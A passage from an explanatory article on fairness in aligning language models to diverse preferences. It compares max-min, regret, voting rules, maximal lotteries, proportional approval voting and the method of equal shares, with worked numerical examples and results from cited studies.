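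Group size is not part of the max-min objective, but it still determines how well a developer can estimate what the group wants. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model on that group's comparisons alone, so the bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is about ten times as large as it would be with the whole dataset. Training then prioritizes the group based on an inaccurate estimate of its preferences.

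Mukherjee and colleagues therefore let the groups share most of the reward model. One layer, trained on everybody's comparisons, learns traits that people may value, such as correctness or brevity. The model then learns only a small set of weights on those traits from each group's own data. The second stage is still max-min. Sharing helps only if the groups have something in common, and the researchers designed their experiments to meet that condition.

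In the harder experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short ones and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score, which was 0.415 when the model was trained on the true rewards rather than estimated ones.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
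|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped a lot when the minority was 10% or less and hurt a little when it was larger, perhaps because a group with enough data does better with its own reward model. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher at 1% than at 5%, so the results probably vary a good deal between training runs. On film reviews, the shared version scored higher at every minority size tested, with 0.687 against 0.590 at 1% and 0.725 against 0.673 at 20%.

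### Min-max regret

A group can have low utility because the policy neglects it or because none of the available replies pleases it much. Max-min treats these cases alike, so Sen's champagne problem arises again. Suppose reply P is worth 1 to group A and 0.2 to group B, while reply Q is worth 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B. Max-min chooses Q, which lowers A's utility by 0.6 and raises B's by 0.1 compared with P.

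*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead minimizes the largest *regret* of any group, where regret is the difference between what a group would get from its own best policy and what it gets from the shared one. P leaves B with a regret of 0.1 and Q leaves A with 0.6, so this rule chooses P. In the 70/30 example it chooses M, as max-min does, because M leaves everyone with a regret of 0.4 and X leaves the minority with 1.

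Regret has a practical advantage for comparison data. Adding 1 to all of the minority's utilities made the worst-off rule switch from M to X, but it leaves every regret unchanged because the constant cancels. However, under regret the ranking of two options can depend on a third. If a new reply were worth 2 to the majority and 0 to the minority, the majority's regret under M would rise to 1.4. X, with a largest regret of 1, would then overtake M even though nobody had changed their mind about either.

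Chidambaram and colleagues first sort annotators into types and train a policy for each type with DPO. They then train one shared policy, repeatedly giving more weight to the types with the most regret. In a test on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. The Mexican group had the largest regret under the new method but made up 30% of the users, so the worst-off group by this measure wasn't the smallest. On a second dataset, of simulated personalities, the largest regret fell less, from 4.14 to 3.44.

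All of these methods need to know what the groups want, and one pairwise comparison per user isn't enough to learn it. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each user to choose among three options. Suppose half the users want long answers and half want short ones. Every pair of lengths then splits 50–50, however strong the preferences are. If users choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, more will pick the medium one when preferences are mild than when they are intense, so the choices also show intensity. With enough users, and under some technical conditions, one such choice per user is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. In the personality test, which included two exactly opposite types, switching from two options to three raised accuracy for those types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. With the true types known and much more data, accuracy was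 about 76%.

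## Decide by voting rules on rankings

The average and worst-off rules depend on how much people gain or lose, while voting rules need only each person's ranking of the options.

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that rankings were the only information about preferences that a collective decision could meaningfully use. It seemed to him to "make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he would have held this view even if both utilities could be measured, because nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. In the 70/30 example, suppose the 30 minority users multiply all their utilities by three. Their choices between lotteries stay the same, but the averages become 0.70 for X, 0.96 for M and 0.90 for Y, so the average rule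 switches from X to M. The result of a vote on rankings stays the same because the rankings don't change.

Rankings also give everyone's vote the same weight, because nobody can rank an option higher than first. If people reported utilities instead, they could gain influence by reporting large ones. However, a ranking leaves out how strong each preference is.

### Three rules and three winners

Voting rules often disagree even when everyone ranks the options honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

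| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 8 × 2 + 4 = 20 points, B gets 9 × 2 + 6 = 24, and C gets 6 × 2 + 13 = 25, so C wins.

*Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first places and repeats until one is left. A starts with 8 first places, B with 9 and C with 6, so the first round eliminates C. Four of C's voters prefer A to B and the other two prefer B to A, so A wins by 12 votes to 11.

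*Ranked pairs* starts with a majority vote on each pair:

| Pair | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | C wins 15–8 | 7 |
| B against C | B wins 13–10 | 3 |
| A against B | A wins 12–11 | 1 |

The rule accepts these results from largest margin to smallest, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted. It places C above A, then B above C. This puts B above A, so the rule skips A's narrow win over B. The ranking is B, C, A, and B wins.

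Under each rule, supporters of the losing options have grounds to complain. C wins the Borda count despite having the fewest first places, although it is also ranked last on the fewest ballots. A wins the runoff even though 15 of the 23 voters prefer C to A, because the runoff never counts the second choices of the nine voters who rank B first. B wins ranked pairs even though 12 voters prefer A to B.

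### Arrow's theorem

The three majority votes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the 18th century. An option that beats every other option in a pairwise vote is a *Condorcet winner*, and this example has none.

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a collective ranking without problems of this kind. His theorem, in its modern form, has five conditions:

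- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.
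- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

With more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. For example, pairwise majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

The Borda count violates independence. Suppose two of the nine voters who rank the options B, C, A move A up to second place. C drops to 23 points and A rises to 22. B still has 24, so it overtakes C and wins, although no voter has changed how they rank B against C.

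The conditions can't all hold, so at least one must be weakened, but weakening the social ordering condition works poorly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules whose strict preferences never form a cycle but whose ties needn't be consistent. Any such rule that meets the other four conditions gives power to an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member has a veto.

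Restricting the domain works better where people's preferences have the right structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three bears choose a temperature for their shared porridge. Papa Bear wants it as hot as possible, Mama Bear wants it as cold as possible, and Baby Bear likes warm best and cold least. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each bear has a favourite point on the same scale and likes an option less the further it lies from that point on either side. When an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority votes never form a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins, which here is Baby Bear's warm porridge. The 70/30 example is also single-peaked, with the options in the order X, M, Y, but its median voter belongs to the majority, so X wins, not the middle option M.

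When preferences have no such structure, voting rules usually give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow, and all three rules in the 23-voter example violate the condition. Giving it up may not be a great loss. Gerry Mackie, a critic of the condition, points to the 2000 US presidential election. Independence would forbid a rule to use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when ranking George W. Bush against Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot and voters' opinions of him were as observable as any others. But rules that violate independence encourage misreporting. The two voters who moved A up prefer B to C, so they would have gained by moving A up even if that misrepresented their preferences.

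The last way out is to collect more than rankings, which brings back the problem of comparing one person's numbers with another's.

### Maximal lotteries

A rule that can choose a mixture of options doesn't have to break a cycle at an arbitrary point. Imagine a game in which two players each name an option and the 23 voters then choose between the two. Each player's payoff is the number of votes by which their option wins or loses. A player who always names B will lose to an opponent who names A, a player who always names A will lose to one who names C, and so on, so players do better by being unpredictable. A *maximal lottery* is a mixture that no opponent can beat on average, which makes it an equilibrium strategy in this game. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that linear programming can find one efficiently.

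For the 23 voters, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against A, for example, B loses by 1 and C wins by 7, so the lottery's average margin is (7 × −1 + 1 × 7)/11 = 0. The average is also 0 against B and against C. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C, the Borda winner, gets the lowest probability because the margin between A and B is the smallest.

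A maximal lottery gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner if there is one. Exact copies of an option don't affect the result, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that this is the only lottery-producing rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to chance.

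However, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as failing *monotonicity*, the condition that moving an option up in someone's ranking should never lower its chances. This can happen with the 23 voters. If one of the two voters who rank the options C, B, A moves A above B, A's margin over B grows from 1 to 3, and the probabilities become 3/13 for A, 7/13 for B and 3/13 for C. A's chance falls from 27% to 23% because a voter ranked it higher, and C's rises from 9% to 23%.

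### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to AI training. "Nash" here refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game, not to Nash welfare, the product of users' utilities.

RLHF fits a reward model that scores one reply at a time. This method instead trains a preference model, which takes two replies to the same prompt and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each reply a single score, it can represent a cycle. The developer then trains a policy to win comparisons against an opponent, which in one version is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Both produce a reply, the preference model compares the two, and its estimate is the policy's reward. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. For a single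 prompt with a finite set of replies and no limit on how far training may move the policy, that policy is a maximal lottery.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with three types of people and three replies. Each type cares about only one pair of replies and chooses at random in the other two. Together, their preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the three replies 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. The RLHF policy always gives the same reply, but it switches to another if the shares change just enough to make the first type the most common.

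Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, which they trained to name a favourite colour. Two of five simulated people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. After training on 2,048 comparisons, the RLHF model almost always answered red, and a model trained by self-play to approximate the maximal lottery almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue. With cyclic preferences, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although the preferences gave no good reason to favour it. These results confirm that the theory holds in actual training, but choosing among three words is much simpler than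 open-ended conversation.

Some would consider red a reasonable choice because all five people rank it first or second, while two rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable replies over those backed by a narrower majority. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

### When a reward model acts as a voting rule

Ordinary RLHF pools comparisons in a way that ranks replies by their Borda count, without anyone having chosen that voting rule. Halpern and colleagues give two conditions for a Bradley–Terry fit to reproduce this ranking exactly. The developer must have enough data to know how the population would vote on every pair of replies, and the model must be able to score each reply independently of the others.

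The proof starts from the best fit, where nudging one reply's reward up or down can't improve the predictions. So the reply's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn alternative must equal its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so a reply with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the model. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Among the 23 voters, A, B and C would tie with one win each.

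The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose four versions of the same reply, Y1 to Y4, replace Y in the 70/30 example, and everyone ranks them in that order because each is slightly less well written than the last. The 70 majority users rank X first, then M, then Y1 to Y4, while the 30 minority users rank Y1 to Y4 first, then M, then X. With six options, a first place is worth five points, so X gets 70 × 5 = 350. Y1 gets 70 × 3 + 30 × 5 = 360 and wins, although 70 of the 100 users still prefer X to it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

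A reward model calculates scores from features of the text so that it can score replies no annotator has seen, which means it can't score each reply independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score replies with a weighted sum of fixed features, and proves that fitting them by standard methods can violate two basic conditions. *Pareto optimality* requires that a reply everyone prefers to another get a higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking that the model can express, the rewards reproduce that ranking. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar methods.

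A Bradley–Terry model can violate Pareto optimality with only two groups and two features. The larger group wants the sum of the features to be high, and the smaller one wants the first feature to be low. The main replies have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the groups rank them in opposite orders. The fit that best balances these disagreements gives a positive weight to the first feature and none to the second. Adding a near-copy of each reply barely changes the fit. If the copy of (0, 0) has features (−0.01, 0.02), both groups slightly prefer it to the original, since its sum is higher and its first feature is lower. But the model gives the copy a lower score, because only the first feature has any weight and that weight is positive.

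Ge and colleagues designed an alternative that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top with the replies that win the most majority votes, as far as unanimous preferences and the model's features allow. But developers train reward models by minimising a loss, a measure of prediction error, and this rule doesn't minimise one.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether developers can keep their usual training and still respect unanimous preferences. A more flexible model isn't enough by itself, since they prove that violations remain possible when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable bounds on its parameters. They conjecture the same for deeper networks and transformers.

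They explain that a model with limited flexibility has to use it where the loss is greatest. Comparisons that are frequent, or between replies with very different features, therefore dominate the fit. The model can get a unanimous preference between two similar replies wrong because the error adds little to the loss.

This suggests changing the data. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit respects every unanimous preference if the differences between compared replies all have the same length and cover every direction equally. If the lengths vary, the fit can violate unanimous preferences even when every direction is covered equally. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but covering every direction equally may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

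Majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. If two groups want different things, majority consistency forces the model to switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's as the split passes 50%. A gradual shift might be better.

The violations in these papers come from carefully placed replies, so the proofs don't show how often real reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model could then prefer a reply that is less helpful and more toxic than the alternative.

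### Votes and minorities

In the 70/30 example, all of these rules choose X. It gets 140 Borda points, against 100 for M and 60 for Y. It wins instant runoff in the first round with 70 first places. It also beats both M and Y by 70 to 30, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so ranked pairs selects it and the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. The minority gets nothing, as it does under the average rule. Voting can also be worse for the minority than averaging. If M were worth 0.99 to everyone, averaging would choose M, but the rankings would stay the same, so these rules would still choose X.

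A much smaller majority has the same power. Kim and colleagues point out that when there are two replies and the population is split almost evenly, both RLHF and Nash Learning from Human Feedback give everything to the side that is slightly ahead. They prove that neither the Borda count nor maximal lotteries can guarantee a group any fixed fraction of its proportional share, however small the fraction. (Other rules that use rankings can give such guarantees.)

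The Borda count sometimes selects a compromise, but this depends on which other replies are on the ballot. If we add two replies that everyone ranks below M, but that the majority ranks above Y and the minority ranks above X, there are five options. M then gets 100 × 3 = 300 points and X gets 70 × 4 = 280, so the minority gets M instead of X.

Defenders of majority rule dispute that choosing X is a failure. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when most people have the same favourite, a model should return it, and they regard a Condorcet winner as the choice that best represents the population. If the developer chose M instead, 70 of the 100 users would vote to replace it with X. Overruling them gives more weight to the other 30, which requires a justification.

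They can also argue that rankings don't show whether M is worth 0.6 to each user or only 0.1, and at 0.1 it would be a poor compromise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the maximal lottery also has the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per user, though distortion concerns only average utility.

Being outvoted also matters less if different people lose each time. Someone who dislikes the usual reply about grief may be in the majority on cooking or code. This doesn't help when the same 30% lose on every prompt, as they might if they disagree with the majority about religion.

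The equilibrium policy's guarantee is also fairly weak. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes it as a win rate of one half against any other policy, and X meets it while giving 30 users their last choice every time. A system that shows each user k replies and lets them pick can achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1), or two thirds with two replies. Drawing extra replies from the equilibrium policy doesn't achieve this, because in the 70/30 example they would all be X.

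## Give each group a share in proportion to its size

In the 70/30 example, majority rule gives the minority nothing. The worst-off rule has the opposite fault of ignoring group size. Defenders of proportionality want size to matter without letting the larger group decide everything, so they think 30% of the people should control about 30% of the decision.

Aziz and colleagues give each of n users control of 1/n of the decision, and users who want the same thing can pool their shares. Thirty like-minded users in 100 therefore control 30% of the decision, and nobody has to identify them as a group first. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF require the developer to sort annotators into groups, and the result depends on the sorting.

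### Justified representation

The theory is most developed for committees, where n voters fill k seats and each voter approves any number of candidates. The candidates can also be projects, or statements in a summary of public opinion. Since n voters share k seats, a group of n/k voters is large enough to claim one seat.

*Justified representation* is the basic guarantee. If at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters must approve a winner. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) strengthens this guarantee for larger groups. If at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of those voters must approve at least ℓ winners.

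A promise to every member of the group can be impossible to keep, even though a promise to only one member sounds weak. Suppose nine voters fill three seats, so three voters can claim one. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve a, voters 3, 4 and 5 approve b, voters 5, 6 and 7 approve c, and voters 7, 8 and 9 approve d. Voters 2, 4, 6 and 8 each approve only one candidate, and those four candidates are all different, so satisfying everybody would take four seats.

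Even under the weaker promise, at most two supporters of any candidate can go without a winner they approve. Three such supporters would themselves be a group with a claim to one.

### Proportional approval voting

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed *proportional approval voting* (PAV) in 1895. A voter who approves one member of a committee adds 1 to its score, a voter who approves two adds 1 + 1/2, a voter who approves three adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, and so on. The committee with the highest score wins.

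Suppose 10 voters fill 10 seats. Seven voters approve everyone on one list of candidates, and the other three approve everyone on another.

| Seats for the seven | Seats for the three | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 23.53 |
| 7 | 3 | 23.65 |
| 6 | 4 | 23.40 |

The best split is seven seats and three. Giving the larger list an eighth seat would add 7 × 1/8 = 0.875 to the total score, but taking the third seat from the smaller list would subtract 3 × 1/3 = 1. If every approved winner counted as a full point, the larger list would take all 10 seats. Plain justified representation would allow nine seats and one, but EJR requires seven and three.

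*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) reports that PAV always satisfies EJR and that, rounding aside, Thiele's fractions are the only ones that divide seats proportionally whenever voters split into separate parties. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows roughly like a logarithm, so PAV is closely related to Nash welfare.

### Phragmén's objection and the method of equal shares

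Thiele's Swedish rival Edvard Phragmén objected that PAV penalizes parties for agreeing on a candidate. In a version of his example, 4,000 voters fill five seats. Everyone approves candidate a, 3,000 voters also approve the four candidates of party B, and the other 1,000 also approve the four candidates of party C. If a takes one seat, a proportional split of the other four gives three to B and one to C.

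PAV gives all four to B. A fourth B seat would be the fifth approved winner for 3,000 voters, which adds 3,000/5 = 600 to the PAV score. A seat for C would be the second approved winner for 1,000 voters, which adds 500. If C's supporters had not approved a, the seat would have added 1,000 and C would have won it. The small party therefore loses its only seat because its supporters approved a consensus candidate.

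Peters and Skowron introduced a rule without this problem, now called the *method of equal shares*. It works with imaginary money:

1. Give each voter one dollar and set the price of a seat at n/k dollars, so that the voters together can afford exactly k seats.
2. For each candidate not yet elected, find the smallest equal payment from supporters that would cover the price. Supporters who have less than that left pay all they have.
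3. Elect the candidate for whom this payment is lowest, and charge the supporters.
4. Repeat until no remaining candidate's supporters can cover the price.

In Phragmén's example a seat costs $800. All 4,000 voters first pay 20 cents each for candidate a, which leaves each of them with 80 cents of their dollar. B's 3,000 supporters then have $2,400, enough for three seats, and C's 1,000 supporters have $800, enough for one. Officials can also justify the result by showing each voter what their dollar bought.

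### What a function of utilities misses

Changing PAV's fractions wouldn't solve this problem. Peters and Skowron call a rule *welfarist* if it chooses a committee by maximising some function of the voters' utilities, here the number of winners each voter approves. They prove that no welfarist rule always divides seats in proportion in elections that, like Phragmén's, have shared candidates.

Two elections, each with six voters, 15 candidates and 12 seats, show why. In the first, which is theirs, voters 1, 2 and 3 approve the same three candidates, and each also approves a different fourth candidate. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves. The first three voters are half the electorate, so they control six seats, enough for all six of their candidates. The others control two seats each. The utilities are therefore (4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2).

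Another 12-seat committee gives every voter exactly three candidates they approve. It leaves out the extra candidates of voters 1 to 3 and includes every candidate the other voters approve. PAV chooses this committee, although voters 1 to 3 are half the electorate and control only three of the 12 seats.

In the second election, the voters form three pairs: 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. Each pair approves two candidates in common. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each approve two more candidates of their own, and voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve one more. Each pair controls four of the 12 seats, enough for its two common candidates and one individual candidate for each voter, so every voter has a utility of 3. The seats could instead go to the common candidates and all the individual candidates of voters 1, 2 and 3, which would give utilities of (4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2).

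Both elections therefore offer the same two lists of utilities, but proportional control requires a different list in each election. A function of utilities must rank the two lists the same way both times, so it gets one election wrong. The utilities don't show which voters share their winners.

Peters and Skowron distinguish a fair distribution of power, which equal shares provides, from a fair distribution of welfare, which PAV provides, and they don't conclude that PAV is simply the worse rule. In the first election, voters with unusual tastes get half as much as the others under equal power, because nobody else helps pay for their candidates. Someone who cares about welfare could reasonably prefer the committee that gives everyone 3.

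Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, shows that a small change brings PAV closer to equal shares. The modified rule may leave seats empty, and it subtracts n/k points from a committee's score for each filled seat. In Phragmén's example, n/k is 800. Candidate a adds 4,000 points, the first B candidate adds 1,500 and the second adds 1,000, but a third would add only 750, so two seats stay empty. Baychkov proves that in elections with this kind of structure there is always a proportional way to fill the remaining seats, here with one more candidate from B and one from C. But if officials fill them with the most approved candidates, both seats go to B, as they do under the original PAV.

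### City budgets

For a city budget, the same method divides the real budget equally among voters, and each project has its own price. In Aziz and Shah's example, a town of 3,000 residents has $7 million, or $2,333 per resident. The 2,000 residents who like A and B can pay $3 million for one of them, but the $1.67 million they have left is too little for the other. The 500 supporters of C have $1.17 million together, but C costs $2 million. D's supporters are in the same position.

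Equal shares therefore funds one project and leaves $4 million unspent. If the town raises everyone's imaginary budget until another project becomes affordable, the 2,000 get their second project when the budgets reach $3,000 each, and the other 1,000 residents still get nothing. Those 1,000 are a third of the town, but they are split evenly between two different projects, and neither half is large enough to claim a $2 million project.

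Real budgets usually contain many smaller projects, which suits the method of equal shares better. The Swiss city of Aarau used it in 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs, and 1,703 people voted, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compares the result with that of the usual greedy method, which funds the projects with the most support until the money runs out. Equal shares funded 17 of 33 projects and gave every district something, while the greedy method would have funded seven and left out at least one district.

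Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have also used equal shares. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how 38 Winterthur residents used a variant in 2025 to divide 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposals. Each resident had one budget for personal preferences and also joined groups that had separate budgets for proposals they judged would benefit the community.

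Recalculations of past votes support the same conclusion. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) covers 35 budgets and finds that equal shares does better on every measure of fairness studied, with slightly lower total satisfaction. *Participatory Budgeting* finds that cities using a proportional rule could often stop dividing the money by district in advance, which would raise voters' total utility. These comparisons assume the ballots would stay the same, but people might vote differently or propose cheaper projects under another rule.

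The method can also reject popular projects. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) re-ran past elections and found that the method would have dropped the four most popular projects. This can happen when a popular project is expensive and its supporters can get more for their money from other projects.

### Fair shares of a mixture

Users can divide time or probability directly in a mixture, so it needs no seats or prices. Aziz and colleagues assume that each user gets a utility of 1 from options they like and 0 from the rest. *Individual fair share* requires each of n users to get a utility of at least 1/n. *Unanimous fair share* requires each member of a group with identical preferences to get a utility of at least the group's fraction of all users. If 10% of listeners like only jazz, jazz must play at least 10% of the time.

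*Random dictatorship* is the simplest rule that gives each group a proportional share. It picks a user at random and carries out that user's first choice, or gives every user's first choice an equal slice of the time. In the 70/30 example, it plays X 70% of the time and Y 30%, so majority users get an average utility of 0.7 and minority users get 0.3.

The compromise M, which the worst-off rule chooses, gives everyone 0.6. That is twice the minority's fair share but less than the majority's 0.7. Proportionality protects large groups as well as small ones, so the majority can use it to reject M.

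However, random dictatorship never plays M, because M is nobody's first choice. If M were worth 0.9 to everyone, all 100 users would prefer it to the 70–30 mixture. Even with M at 0.6, playing X 25% of the time and M 75% would keep the majority at 0.7 and raise the minority from 0.3 to 0.45.

The *conditional utilitarian rule*, which Duddy proposed in 2015, takes some account of shared options. Each user still controls 1/n of the mixture, but gives it to whichever of their approved options have the most approvals overall. If all 100 users approve M, everyone gives their share to M, which plays all the time. If nobody approves M, the result matches random dictatorship. If only the minority approves M, M and Y tie at 30 approvals and get 15% each.

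This gives a different result from leximin for the four colleagues who share a radio. Ben, Carla and Dev each give their quarter of the time to news, which has three supporters. Ana, who likes jazz and rock, splits her quarter between them. News plays 75% of the time and Ana's utility is 0.25, half of what leximin gives her. If 50 more news listeners joined, Ana's utility would drop to 1/54, while leximin would keep it at 0.5.

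Aziz and colleagues prove that the rule gives every like-minded group its fair share and gives nobody a reason to misreport. It can waste some utility, though, as Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, illustrate with five voters and four options. Suppose the options are radio stations:

| Listener | Likes | Utility under the rule | Utility with 70% pop, 30% rock |
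|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pop | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | pop, jazz | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | pop, news | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | rock, jazz | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | rock, news | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Pop has three supporters and the other stations have two each. The rule gives pop 60% of the airtime, rock 20%, and jazz and news 10% each. Replacing jazz and news with more pop and rock would help the first listener and hurt nobody.

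But the improved mixture breaks a stronger condition called *group fair share*. It requires that, for any set of users, the options that at least one of them likes together receive at least that set's proportional share. Listeners 4 and 5 are 40% of the group, but the stations they like would get only 30% of the time. They lose control over a tenth of the time but no utility, so whether this is unfair depends on whether control matters for its own sake. Brandl and colleagues show that group fair share holds exactly when one can divide the mixture into equal parts, one per user, with each user's part going only to options that user approves.

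### Learning proportions from comparisons

An AI developer can't run random dictatorship on pooled pairwise comparisons, because the comparisons don't show how many people rank each reply first. Suppose half of the users rank the replies X, M, Y and the other half rank them Y, M, X. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them M, X, Y and the other half Y, X, M. Random dictatorship would choose X or Y in the first population, and M or Y in the second.

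Kim and colleagues get as close as they can with *population-proportional alignment*. If 70% of people prefer X to M, at most 30% can rank M first. The tightest such limit for each reply is its lowest share in any pairwise vote, and the method makes the reply's probability proportional to that limit. In the 70/30 example, the limits are 0.7 for X, 0.3 for M and 0.3 for Y. They add up to 1.3, so the policy chooses X 54% of the time, and M and Y 23% each. M gets a share although nobody ranks it first, because the comparisons are consistent with up to 30% of people doing so.

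Each group of users with the same first choice therefore sees that reply at least 77% (1/1.3) as often as strict proportionality would require. The guarantee weakens as the number of serious contenders grows. With ten replies, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash Learning from Human Feedback gave some groups nothing. The new method gave every group at least 49% of its proportional share, but its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in only 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF. Developers can adjust a setting in the method to trade proportionality for a higher win rate.

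The differences were smaller on a language model with 3 billion parameters. When groups wanted different styles of answer, the worst-served group got 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under DPO, and the win rate against the original model was 84.0%, compared with 84.8% under DPO. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO. GPT-4.1 classified the answers by which group they suited, which added noise.

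*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with several weighted ones. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of replies, the models that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the fraction of annotators who prefer it. The developer trains a policy on each reward model. The system can then sample a policy according to its weight, show the user answers from several policies, or let the user choose a policy.

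To build the set, the developer trains one reward model on the fraction of annotators who chose each reply, trains the next to correct the remaining errors, and then readjusts all the weights. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of annotators. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched annotators' splits better than any single deterministic reward could, even one that predicted every majority correctly. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

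Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee proportional outcomes, however. For the 70/30 example, one perfectly calibrated set has a reward that ranks the replies X, M, Y with weight 0.7 and another that ranks them Y, M, X with weight 0.3. Sampling from it reproduces random dictatorship. Another set ranks them X, M, Y with weight 0.4, X, Y, M with weight 0.3 and M, Y, X with weight 0.3. It also matches all three pairwise votes exactly, but sampling from it never produces Y:

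| Mixture | X | M | Y | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship, or first calibrated set | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second calibrated set | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 54% | 23% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.37 |

Halpern and colleagues note that avoiding this would take richer data, such as rankings or best-of-several choices.

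With full rankings, a developer could try to compress thousands of them into a few that represent the rest. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study three standards for reducing n rankings to k:

- **Positional proportionality:** if 30% of people place a reply in their top three, about 30% of the output rankings do too, and likewise for every other position.
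- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** if 30% of people have the same set of replies at the top, in any order, about 30% of the output rankings have that set at the top.
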